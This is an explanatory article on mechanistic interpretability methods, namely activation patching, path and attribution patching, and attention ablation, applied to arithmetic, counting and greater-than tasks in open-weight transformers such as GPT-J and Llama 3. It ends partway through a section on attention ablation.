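# Causal interventions on attention and hidden states to test numerical reasoning in transformers

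## How a transformer handles numbers, and what it means to intervene

In a causal intervention on a language model, a researcher changes some of the model's internal values while it processes a text and measures how the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Numerical tasks suit it well because a sum has one correct answer, a researcher can change one operand and leave the rest of the prompt alone, and a hypothesis about the mechanism often predicts exactly which wrong number the model should produce after a given change.

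Such experiments need access to a model's internals, so researchers run them on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most models in this literature have roughly 3 to 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of 2026, and a finding about one model does not necessarily hold for another.

### From "6+8=" to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that take a text and produce probabilities for what comes next. They process the text as tokens, which are words, word pieces, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For "6+8=", Meta's Llama 3 receives a marker for the start of the text and then four tokens ("6", "+", "8" and "="). A lookup table maps each token to a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter version. The vectors then pass through a series of layers (32 in that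 version), each of which updates the vector at every position. The vector at a position after a given layer is called the hidden state of that position at that layer, and the sequence of these vectors through the layers is called the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions and consists of several attention heads working side by side. From each hidden state a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "=", the head multiplies that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

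head output at i = Σ w(i,j) · v(j), with w(i,j) proportional to exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d), for all j ≤ i

Here d is the length of a key. The formula omits a final matrix that brings the result back to full size. Queries and keys determine which positions a head copies information from, and values determine what it copies. A head that puts most of its weight on "8" while it updates "=" copies information about the 8 to the end of the prompt. Many models also rotate queries and keys to encode how far apart two tokens are. Because j never exceeds i, no position receives information from a later one, so the hidden states at "6" are the same whether an 8 or a 3 follows.

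The other part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms one position's hidden state without looking at any other position. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to the incoming vector with some strength and adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by that strength. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at "=" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities, with "14" the most probable token if the model answers correctly.

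In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced four-token prompts such as "226 − 68 =" along this route in Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads carried information from the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers raised the score of the right answer. Classifiers trained to read the answer from hidden states succeeded only at the last position, and only from about layer 16 onwards. Researchers disagree about how the MLPs get from two operands to a sum.

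For a single position, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the work of layer l as an addition:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

The hidden state after layer l, h(l), equals the hidden state before it plus the attention output a(l) and the MLP output m(l). The attention output is the sum of the contributions from the layer's heads. Each layer therefore adds to its input rather than overwriting it, so the final hidden state is the token's starting vector plus the attention and MLP outputs of every layer.

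Because each layer adds its outputs to the hidden state, a researcher can replace one term of the sum alone. Suppose she runs "6+3=" and stores layer 20's MLP output at the "=" position as m′(20). She then runs "6+8=" and replaces the MLP output at the same layer and position, m(20), with m′(20). The hidden state after layer 20 becomes h(20) − m(20) + m′(20), while the contributions of the 19 layers below and of layer 20's own attention stay the same. If the prediction moves from 14 towards 9, that MLP output carried something that distinguishes the two sums. The layers above compute from the altered hidden state, so the measured effect also includes how their outputs change.

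### How numbers become tokens

The tokeniser, the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens, determines how much of a number is at one position. Llama 3 has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. So do Microsoft's Phi 4 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, which Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) examined in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. GPT-J and Pythia, older open models from EleutherAI, have such tokens for a shorter range. Google's Gemma models split every number into digits, and so do Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023).

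| Models | Integers with a token of their own | Tokens in "347" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Phi 4, OLMo 2 | 0–999 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0–557 | 1 |
| GPT-J | 0–361 (after a space) | 1 |
| Qwen, Gemma | 0–9 | 3 |

Llama 3 uses one token for both 99 and 100, while Gemma and Qwen use two tokens for 99 and three for 100, according to the token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). In a model that splits numbers into digits, an extra digit in an operand therefore shifts every later token by one position, so prompts with operands of different lengths no longer line up.

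Llama 3 has its own problem with numbers above 999. Its tokeniser splits long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left (*Number Cookbook*, 2024). *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "1337", which GPT-4's tokeniser splits by the same rule into "133" and "7". The last token then holds only the units, whereas the single token "337" holds the hundreds, tens and units.

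Tokenisation also changes what a model has to work out at once. After "6+8=", Llama 3 must produce "14" in one step. Qwen produces "1", reads it back as input, and then produces "4". To get the "1" right, it has to establish that the sum reaches ten, but it can work out the 4 in the next step. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, isolated this effect in four-layer transformers trained from scratch on three-digit addition. They varied the formats of the operands and the answer separately, and wrote numbers units-first so that carries ran in reading order. When the model produced the answer digit by digit, a classifier at the "=" position could read the units digit but hardly anything of the other two. When the answer was one token, the classifier could read all three digits by the last layer. The format of the operands had little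 effect on this pattern, but it did affect accuracy. Among the best checkpoints, models with one-token answers got 98.9% right from digit-by-digit operands and 85.3% from whole-number operands.

With digits in the usual order, the next digit became partly readable ahead of time, as expected if the leading digit depends on a possible carry. A similar pattern appears in a full-sized model, Gemma 2 9B. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found many neurons in it sensitive to the hundreds digit about to be generated, a group sensitive to the tens digit that shrank after a few layers, and none sensitive to the units digit.

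Most intervention studies nevertheless use Llama 3-type models and numbers small enough to fit in one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark used operands from 0 to 99, citing "simplicity". Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, used operands up to 100 and answers below 1,000. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) keeps only sums from 200 to 999. Single-token numbers are convenient because each operand sits at one known position, prompts have equal length, and one set of scores covers the whole answer.

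As a result, these studies never observe a model passing a carry from one answer token to the next or aligning the pieces of a long number. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) partly fills this gap with sums of three 10-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B and of three 12-digit numbers in Qwen3-8B, where the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2. There is also some evidence that number representations depend on the tokeniser. In models trained on six-digit addition, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports number vectors with components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 when the tokeniser split numbers into groups of three digits, but no such components when most six-digit numbers were single tokens. Readers often cannot check for such effects, because only 11 of the 120 recent papers on numeric reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed mention how their models tokenise numbers.

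### Information that is present and information that is used

Three questions about how a model handles numbers require separate evidence: whether it answers a numerical problem correctly, whether a researcher can read the relevant quantity from its hidden states, and whether changing that quantity inside the model changes the answer.

We can check whether a model answers a numerical question correctly from its output alone. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?". The models got between 50% and 70% right, where guessing gives 50%. Llama 2 7B nearly always named the second number.

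To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a probe, a simple model that takes hidden states as input and predicts a quantity. Yuchi and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state for the same questions, and it identified the larger number in 93% to 99% of cases, even for Llama 2 7B. Comparing the probe with the models' own answers is somewhat unfair, because the probe was trained on the task while the models saw only one worked example. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the models' own average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Still, the probe could read the correct comparison from the hidden states of models that mostly failed to report it. Yuchi and colleagues state explicitly that probing shows what a model represents, not whether it uses that information.

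A probe's failure is also weak evidence that a model lacks precise information. Earlier linear probes recovered numbers from Llama-type models only roughly, which suggested that the models stored them imprecisely. But number vectors in most of these models follow sine and cosine waves, and when Kadlčík and colleagues built a probe around that pattern, it recovered the exact integer almost every time. The same probe scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled number vectors.

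To learn whether a model uses a quantity, one has to change that quantity inside the model. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues ran "347 + 231 =" (answer 578) and replaced the activations of neurons they had linked to the units digit with those from "261 + 512 =" (answer 773). The output became 573, which has the original hundreds and tens digits and the units digit of the second answer. Across 200 such pairs in Llama 3 8B, swapping the neurons linked to a digit produced exactly the predicted number 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. These neurons therefore help determine their digit, though the swap was often not enough to decide it.

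Within one network, probe accuracy can be low where a hidden state affects the answer and high where it doesn't. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count shapes. In the middle layers, probes read the total count poorly from image patches that contained a shape. Yet copying one such patch's hidden state from a two-shape image into a one-shape image, at a spot where both images had the same shape, changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate on these patches, but copying their hidden states had no effect on the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the network had already collected the count elsewhere by then.

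The general point, that information a probe can decode need not affect a model's behaviour, is older than the work on numbers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces it to Hewitt and Liang in 2019 and to the "amnesic probing" of Elazar and colleagues in 2021, who removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Removing information completely is difficult. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction a probe relied on from the hidden states of small sequence models, trained a new probe on what remained, and recovered the original accuracy. A model may hold a quantity in two places, and deleting one copy tests only whether the model depends on that copy.

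Sometimes a probe identifies something the model uses. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can miscount objects even when their hidden states contain the right count. Shifting the hidden states of one small model, InternVL2-1B, along the probe's direction improved its counting by 6 to 8 percentage points on two of four synthetic datasets, but shifting them too far undid the gain.

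### Tasks and interventions

The numerical tasks in this literature fall into three families, which differ in where the quantity of interest is found. In arithmetic ("6+8=", "42+20−15="), the prompt gives the operands at known positions but not the result.

In rule inference, the model continues a sequence such as "3, 7, 11, 15," or applies a pattern it has to infer from examples. The most important quantity, the step of 4 in this sequence, does not appear in the prompt, so a researcher must first find out whether the model represents it.

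In a counting task, the model must report how many items of some kind a text contains. The total does not appear in the text, and a running count may build up along the list. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) therefore distinguishes the hidden states at the items, which can hold the count so far, from the hidden state at the answer position, which supports the final number. In a plain list, the third item is also in third position, so it is hard to tell a stored count from a stored position.

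In most interventions on these tasks, the researcher copies an activation from one run of the model, the source run, and inserts it into another, the target run.

- **Activation patching** replaces the output of one component in the target run, such as a head or an MLP, with its value from the source run and measures how the prediction changes.
- **Attention ablation** removes or neutralises a head's output, or blocks attention between chosen positions, to find out what the model can no longer do.
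- **Hidden-state substitution** replaces a position's whole hidden state, or its part within a chosen subspace, with the corresponding values from another run.

Papers use these names loosely. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing" as synonyms for patching, and counts copying a whole hidden state as one form of it. The size of the replaced piece still matters, because one head's output contains only what that head added in one layer, while a whole hidden state contains all the information accumulated at that position, which can include information about the position itself.

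## Activation patching

Copying one MLP output from "6+3=" into "6+8=", as in the earlier example, tests a single component at a single position. In an activation patching study, researchers repeat such a replacement across the whole model. Adapted to arithmetic, the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda describe has six steps:

1. Choose two prompts with different answers and the same number of tokens, such as "6+8=" and "2+3=".
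2. Choose what to copy, for example the MLP output of layer 20 at the "=" position.
3. Run the model on one prompt and store that output (the source run).
4. Run the model on the other prompt and overwrite the same output with the stored one (the target run).
5. Compare the scores of the two answers with their scores in an unpatched run on the target prompt (the readout).
6. Repeat for every layer, position and component of interest.

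The full sweep shows where a copied output changes the answer. It helps if the model can solve both prompts, because a failed transfer might otherwise mean that the model could not do the sum, so *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* keeps only pairs that the unmodified model answers correctly.

The map covers only what differs between the prompts. "11 + 7 =" and "11 × 7 =" differ in the operator, so patching between them picks out components that carry the operator or depend on it. A component that carries only the 11 has the same output in both runs, so copying that output changes nothing. The researcher needs a pair with different operands to find it. Components that work the same way for every question, such as any that lead the model to produce a number rather than a word, appear in neither map.

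### Restoring an answer and breaking it

To explain why a model answers 14 to "6+8=", a researcher can copy a component's output from that run into a run on "2+3=" and check whether the model now answers 14. This tests whether the copied output is sufficient for the answer. She can also copy from the "2+3=" run into the "6+8=" run and check whether the model stops answering 14, which tests whether the original output was necessary. Many papers call the first test "denoising" and the second "noising", and label the prompts "clean" (here "6+8=") and "corrupted" (here "2+3=").

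Restoring and breaking can give opposite results for the same component. For example, an attention head might bring only the first operand to the "=" position. Copying its output from "6+8=" into "2+3=" supplies a 6 while other heads still supply the 3, so the model should answer 9 rather than 14, and the head looks unimportant. Copying its output the other way supplies a 2 alongside the 8, so the model should answer 10 instead of 14. Only breaking identifies this head, because the sum needs both operands and restoring supplies just one.

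Breaking a component can also understate its importance when other components can do the same job. If two heads each bring the 6 to the end of the prompt and either is enough, breaking one leaves the 14 unchanged. Some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the broken component appeared less than a third as important as it was.

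Restoring the correct answer can mislead about where the model computes it. A late MLP output at "=" depends on what the lower layers have computed from the 6 and the 8. If copying that output restores the 14, the answer passes through it, but an earlier layer may have computed the answer. Researchers therefore choose whether to restore or break the answer based on their question. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), for instance, breaks addition to find its necessary components.

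### The founding study on arithmetic

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, applied patching to all four arithmetic operations. They mainly studied GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and repeated the analysis on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. For each operation they used six question templates from Karpas and colleagues (2022), such as "How much is 11 plus 7?", and drew 50 pairs of prompts with different operands for each template. They used numbers up to 300, so that each was a single token, and put two solved examples before every question. GPT-J answered 67.8% of the questions correctly, ranging from 40.8% on division to 82.8% on multiplication. LLaMA got 97.2%, but only on questions with one-digit results, because its tokeniser splits numbers into digits.

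For each layer and position, they copied the whole attention output or the whole MLP output from the source run into the target run. Call the source prompt's answer r and the target prompt's answer r′. P is a probability in the unpatched target run and P* the same probability after the patch. They scored each patch by its indirect effect:

IE = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

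The first term is the relative rise of the source answer and the second the relative fall of the target answer.

In GPT-J, the first-layer MLP had a large effect at each operand, which is unsurprising because the operands are the tokens that differ. The attention outputs of layers 11 to 18 and the MLP outputs around layer 20 also had large effects at the last position. Stolfo and colleagues suggested that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs turn them into a result.

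That first map could not establish this division of labour because changing the operands usually changes the result too, so a component that carries either one would show an effect. Stolfo and colleagues therefore reran the experiment on pairs with different operands and the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. An output that holds only the operands still differs between these runs, but copying one that holds only the result, 32, should have no effect because it is the same in both.

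The attention outputs seemed to carry the operands, since their effects kept the same shape across layers and peaked at layer 13 in both experiments. The late MLPs seemed to carry the result, since the MLP effect was largest at layers 19 and 20 when the results differed, but dropped sharply and was largest at layers 14 to 18 when the results were equal. To quantify this, Stolfo and colleagues summed log(IE + 1) over all MLPs at all positions and calculated the share from MLPs in the upper half of the network at the last position.

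| Model | Share of late MLPs, results differ | Share of late MLPs, results equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Goat | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |

Shares are used because the raw effects in the two experiments are not comparable. When r and r′ are the same number, the formula reduces to (P* − P)² / (2 · P · P*). A patch that lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.40 then scores only 0.08, whereas scores can easily reach several units when the results differ. Some of the drop at the late MLPs therefore comes from the formula. The formula cannot explain why the peak moved to other layers, or why the late MLPs lost so much of their share while the first-layer MLPs at the operands kept a large effect.

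Counts of actual answers support the same conclusion. On pairs of questions with the same result, patching layers 19 and 20 was more likely to correct a wrong answer, while patching layers 14 to 17 was more likely to make a right answer wrong. We would expect this if layers 19 and 20 hold a result that is valid for both questions and the layers below hold operands that fit only one.

The late MLPs mattered much less when GPT-J did not have to calculate. Their share was 8.7% when the model only had to retrieve a number from a short text ("Paul has…") and 4.2% for factual questions. In layer 19, half of the 400 most influential neurons for sums in digits were also among the top 400 for sums in words. The overlap was 22–23% with number retrieval and 9–10%, about the level expected by chance, with factual questions.

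The late site also seems to depend on whether a model can do the task. After fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B's accuracy on three-operand questions rose from 0.9% to 39.7%, and the late MLPs' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. However, the control is weaker here because their share on pairs with equal results also rose, from 6.7% to 13.6%.

Later work has confirmed this outline and added detail. Stolfo and colleagues treated each layer's attention as one block, and Nikankin and colleagues later showed that a few heads carry the operand and operator information in Llama 3 8B. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) patched last-position attention outputs in GPT-NeoX-20B, using prompt pairs that differed in exactly one operand or in the operator. They found that layers 12 to 19 carried this information. When the source prompt had a minus in place of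 the plus, patching layer 14 alone cut the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%.

They also converted intermediate hidden states directly into token predictions. The correct sum appeared from about layer 26 for small numbers, but only around layers 35 to 40 for larger ones. The "+" was clearly readable after the attention step of layer 37, long after layer 14, where replacing it had done so much damage.

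### How the readout changes the map

Stolfo and colleagues' measure is very sensitive to how unlikely the source answer was before the patch. Suppose a patch raises P(r) from 0.02 to 0.30 and lowers P(r′) from 0.60 to 0.40. The first term of the formula is 0.28/0.02 = 14 and the second is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, so the indirect effect is 7.25, nearly all of it from the small first denominator. Other readouts describe the same patch quite differently:

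| Readout | Before the patch | After the patch | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the source answer | 0.02 | 0.30 | +0.28 |
| Log P(r) − log P(r′) | −3.4 | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| Indirect effect | – | – | 7.25 |
| Top-ranked answer | r′ | r′ | none |

If P(r) starts at 0.002 instead of 0.02 and still ends at 0.30, the change in probability is almost the same and the log-probability difference shifts by 5.4, but the indirect effect jumps to about 75.

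Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, observed this in practice. They reran addition, subtraction and multiplication in GPT-J, kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and patched one MLP at a time at the last position. Using Stolfo and colleagues' measure, they reproduced an extremely pronounced peak. They traced its height to the measure's first term, which magnifies the differences between layers because its denominator is usually tiny when the target prompt has different operands. The peak's location is more reliable than its height, since Stolfo and colleagues found the same sites when they repeated their analysis with log-probabilities.

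Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which equals the log-probability difference in the table. Dividing the shift caused by a patch by the gap between the unpatched source and target runs gives a score of 0 for no effect and 1 for full transfer. If the source run in the example makes r 30 times as likely as r′, and the target run makes r′ 30 times as likely as r, the patch scores 0.46. The measure is roughly linear in what each component adds to the hidden state, so it detects partial contributions. A readout that checks only the top answer can miss them. For example, the strict transfer rate in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* counts a success only when the output equals the source prompt's sum.

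Another weakness of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. If the source answer starts at a probability of 0.02, a component that works against that answer can lower its probability by at most 0.02. Zhang and Nanda found that such components can go undetected.

The logit difference can also give false positives. Suppose a patch only disrupts the model, so that P(r′) falls from 0.60 to 0.05 while P(r) stays at 0.02. The log-probability difference still shifts by 2.5, almost as much as in the first example, although the patch transferred no information about the source answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking the two answers separately.

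How a researcher makes the contrasting prompt matters as much as the measure. Zhang and Nanda tested two methods, replacing the operands with other numbers and adding random noise to the operands' vectors. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper, but the two methods agreed for multiplication. In tests of factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL, noise instead gave peaks two to five times higher. Sharper peaks therefore don't show which method is better. Zhang and Nanda object to noise because it creates inputs unlike anything in training, which can disrupt heads that have nothing to do with the missing information. They found signs of this in GPT-2 small and recommend replacing tokens wherever possible.

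### Path patching and the greater-than circuit

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the altered hidden state. If copying the output of head A changes the answer, A may influence the prediction directly, through a later MLP, or both. Path patching separates these cases by letting only one chosen component receive the copied output.

Path patching is straightforward because the residual stream is a sum. If x is the input to an MLP and a is the contribution of head A to that input, the researcher feeds the MLP x − a + a′, where a′ is A's output in the source run, while every other component still receives the original a. Any change in the answer must then come from A's effect on that MLP. This is more precise than ordinary patching but takes many more runs, so researchers often begin with ordinary patching. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used ordinary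 patching on Gemma 2 9B to find roughly which layers were important, then moved to path patching. The task was addition, with worked examples whose answers were all off by one.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching to reconstruct a whole numerical mechanism in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model tends to continue with a two-digit number above 32. The contrasting prompt changes only the start year, to one ending in 01, so nearly every two-digit continuation is valid.

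Hanna and colleagues identified a circuit, a small subset of the network's components and connections that computes the output for this task. The final MLPs in the circuit raise the probability of years later than the start year. Related tasks activated the same circuit, which suggests that its mechanism for "greater than" is not specific to sentences about wars.

Zhang and Nanda later tested whether ordinary patching could find the circuit's attention heads. When they used 01 as the replacement year, patching recovered heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 (numbered by layer, then head). When they used random noise instead, the maps showed little clear localisation. Only heads 7.10 and 9.1 appeared with both methods on all three measures they tried.

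Since then, the greater-than task has become a standard test for programs that search for circuits automatically. The usual measure of a circuit is its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the circuit is left running. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) measures performance as the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. It also checks whether the circuit and the full model predict the same year. This is a stricter test, because a circuit can score well on faithfulness while predicting 45 where the full model predicts 42.

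Earlier automatic methods included or excluded a connection at all positions together, even if it mattered only at the start year. The same paper treated each position separately and found circuits of similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching is slow. For GPT-J, a sweep over one type of component took Stolfo and colleagues about 15 hours on a single data-centre graphics processor. Attribution patching replaces the sweep with an estimate. Let M be the readout, a the component's output in the target run, and a + δ its output in the source run. The exact effect of the patch is

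Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

and attribution patching approximates it by

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

where the gradient ∇M(a) tells how fast the readout changes as each entry of a changes. One backward pass through the network, the operation that training also uses, gives this gradient for every component at once. Edge attribution patching applies the idea to connections. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input, then keeps the connections with the largest scores. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough for the whole network.

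The estimate assumes that the readout keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the patch. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two numbers, and the patch raises the correct number's score from 4 below the other's to 4 above. The head's weight on the correct number rises from 0.018 to 0.982, a change of 0.96. The estimate predicts a rise of only 0.14, because the weight barely responds to the score at the starting point. The estimate may therefore be low even for a component that matters a great deal.

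Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of attribution patching's error comes from the network's response downstream of the patched component, rather than from the component itself. The leading term of the error is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and the matrix H describes how the gradient changes with the activation. In three model families, the downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Earlier fixes addressed only the component, so they missed the main source of error.

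A second backward pass yields the missing term, and applying the patch in several small steps improves the estimate further. On greater-than prompts, Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five most influential components, relative to the range of true effects. Five correction steps reduced this error from 44% to 23% in GPT-2 and from 20% to 7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The overlap between GPT-2's estimated and true top five heads rose from 70% to 83%. They report altering these prompts by putting a random token at a fixed position, not by changing the start year. The results show how good the approximation is but provide little evidence about how the models compare years.

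A single correction step can also increase the error. On a task about names in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the patch was too large for one step. Comparing the size of the correction with the original estimate gives a rough warning. At the recommended threshold in Pythia-410M, this comparison caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off.

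On a single prompt, attribution patching's errors have the same sign for many components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) therefore used a small sample of exact patches to estimate a shift that improves the remaining scores. This cut the average error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact patches of the highest-scoring components. The method also reduced error in a model with 32 billion parameters. The tests covered names, facts and grammar but not arithmetic, so they don't show whether errors on sums follow the same pattern.

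On the greater-than task, how well a gradient method works can be hard to predict. *EAP-GP* (2025) compared three methods in several sizes of GPT-2, each discarding about 97% of the connections. The variant that averages gradients along a path between the two activations was the most faithful in one model (100%) and the least faithful in another (93%).

### Computing a sum and checking it

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, used edge attribution patching to ask why models that can add often fail to notice wrong sums. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-Mini. Each prompt gave a short word problem, a worked solution such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the beginning of a verdict that the model had to complete with a word like "valid" or "invalid". The error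 was either in the equation or in the final answer. The contrasting prompt had no error. (In this paper the "clean" prompts are the ones with mistakes, because those elicit the behaviour under study.)

For each of eight templates, Bertolazzi and colleagues ranked the connections using 5,000 pairs of prompts. They then added connections until the circuit reproduced between 99% and 101% of the full model's logit difference on 1,000 further pairs. This took between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. Most were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that a highly faithful circuit may still be incomplete, because a gradient estimate can overlook connections that exact patching would find.

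Several heads in these circuits, which Bertolazzi and colleagues named consistency heads, attended strongly from the digits of the final answer to those of the equation's result when the digits matched. A model that relies on these heads should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". All four models did badly on such prompts. The mathematical version of Qwen 2.5 classified 3% of the pairs correctly, the ordinary version and Llama 12% each, and Phi-3-Mini 41%.

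One experiment tested the heads directly by copying attention patterns from prompts with an error only in the equation, which the models could detect, into prompts where the same error appeared twice. Changing two to six heads per model greatly improved detection. The copied attention weights were multiplied by more than three, which made the intervention stronger than an ordinary patch. The result shows that these heads can control the verdict, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at their normal strength.

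When Bertolazzi and colleagues cut the prompt off after "5 + 8 =", every model gave the correct sum. The circuits for this task had most of their connections in higher layers, and in three of the models, probes could read the correct sum only from the upper layers. Checking thus happens in the middle layers, before the sum is fully available. In Phi-3-Mini, however, probes already had some success in the middle layers. It was also the best model at catching repeated errors, which fits the explanation, although one model is weak evidence.

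If this account is right, supplying the sum in an earlier layer should help the model check it. To test this in the ordinary Qwen 2.5, Bertolazzi and colleagues added the layer 22 hidden state at the first digit of the equation's result to the layer 1 hidden state at the second digit. The model then detected most of the repeated errors, with little loss on prompts that had an error only in the equation. Phi-3-Mini and the mathematical version of Qwen also improved markedly, but Llama did not respond in the same way.

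## Attention ablation

"Attention ablation" can mean either replacing a head's output or stopping one position from attending to another. These operations remove different information, and each can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to that information.

### Replacing a head's output

A head might copy the first operand of "6+8=" to the "=" position. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, so the head adds nothing to the hidden state. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average over many prompts, such as other sums. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other prompt, such as "2+8=". This is the same operation as breaking an answer by patching.

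Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out is an arbitrary value to the model. A head may add nearly the same vector for every sum, plus a smaller part that depends on the operand. Later layers were trained with that constant part present. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only the prompt's difference from the average.

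The difference between zero and mean ablation grows when researchers ablate much of a network at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits by removing 71–95% of a model's connections. Models with 410 million parameters or more had accuracy below 0.4% with zero ablation, compared with 14% to 68% with mean ablation.

Mean ablation has a weakness too, because the average of many outputs may be a vector that the head never produces on a real prompt. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this objection but argues that averages are still preferable to patching between paired prompts, because patching misses components that behave the same way within each pair. For example, patching from "2+8=" into "6+8=" leaves the 8 in place, while averaging over many sums removes it.

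Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* used all three methods on the heads it had linked to off-by-one addition. Each time, the share of off-by-one answers fell to 0% and the share of ordinary sums rose to 100%. Because the result held for all three replacement values, it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one of them.

### Blocking attention between positions

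Replacing a head's output removes everything the head brings to a position. To remove only what comes from one particular token, researchers use attention knockout, which *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) proposed for studying factual questions. To stop position i from attending to position j, the researcher adds a mask M(i,j) to the attention score before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights:

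w(i,j) ∝ exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d + M(i,j)), with M(i,j) = −∞

Setting an attention score to −∞ before the softmax makes the attention weight zero, because exp(−∞) is zero. Transformers already use this mask to hide later tokens from earlier ones. A 2023 study applied it to every head in several neighbouring layers at once (five in GPT-J). Blocking attention from the last position to the subject of the question, such as "Elvis Presley", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

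When we block an attention edge, the remaining weights grow because they must still sum to one. For example, a head that updates the last of three tokens, "6", "+" and "8", might have exponentiated scores of 6, 3 and 1. Dividing by their total of 10 gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If we block the edge to "6", the total falls to 4 and the other two weights become 0.75 and 0.25. *WISH* (2026) derives the general rule that blocking an edge divides each remaining weight by one minus the blocked weight, which is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in this example.

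| Operation | Weight on "6" | Weight on "+" | Weight on "8" | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6·v(6) + 0.3·v(+) + 0.1·v(8) |
| Block the edge to "6" | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75·v(+) + 0.25·v(8) |
| Set the value of "6" to zero | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3·v(+) + 0.1·v(8) |
| Set the head's output to zero | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

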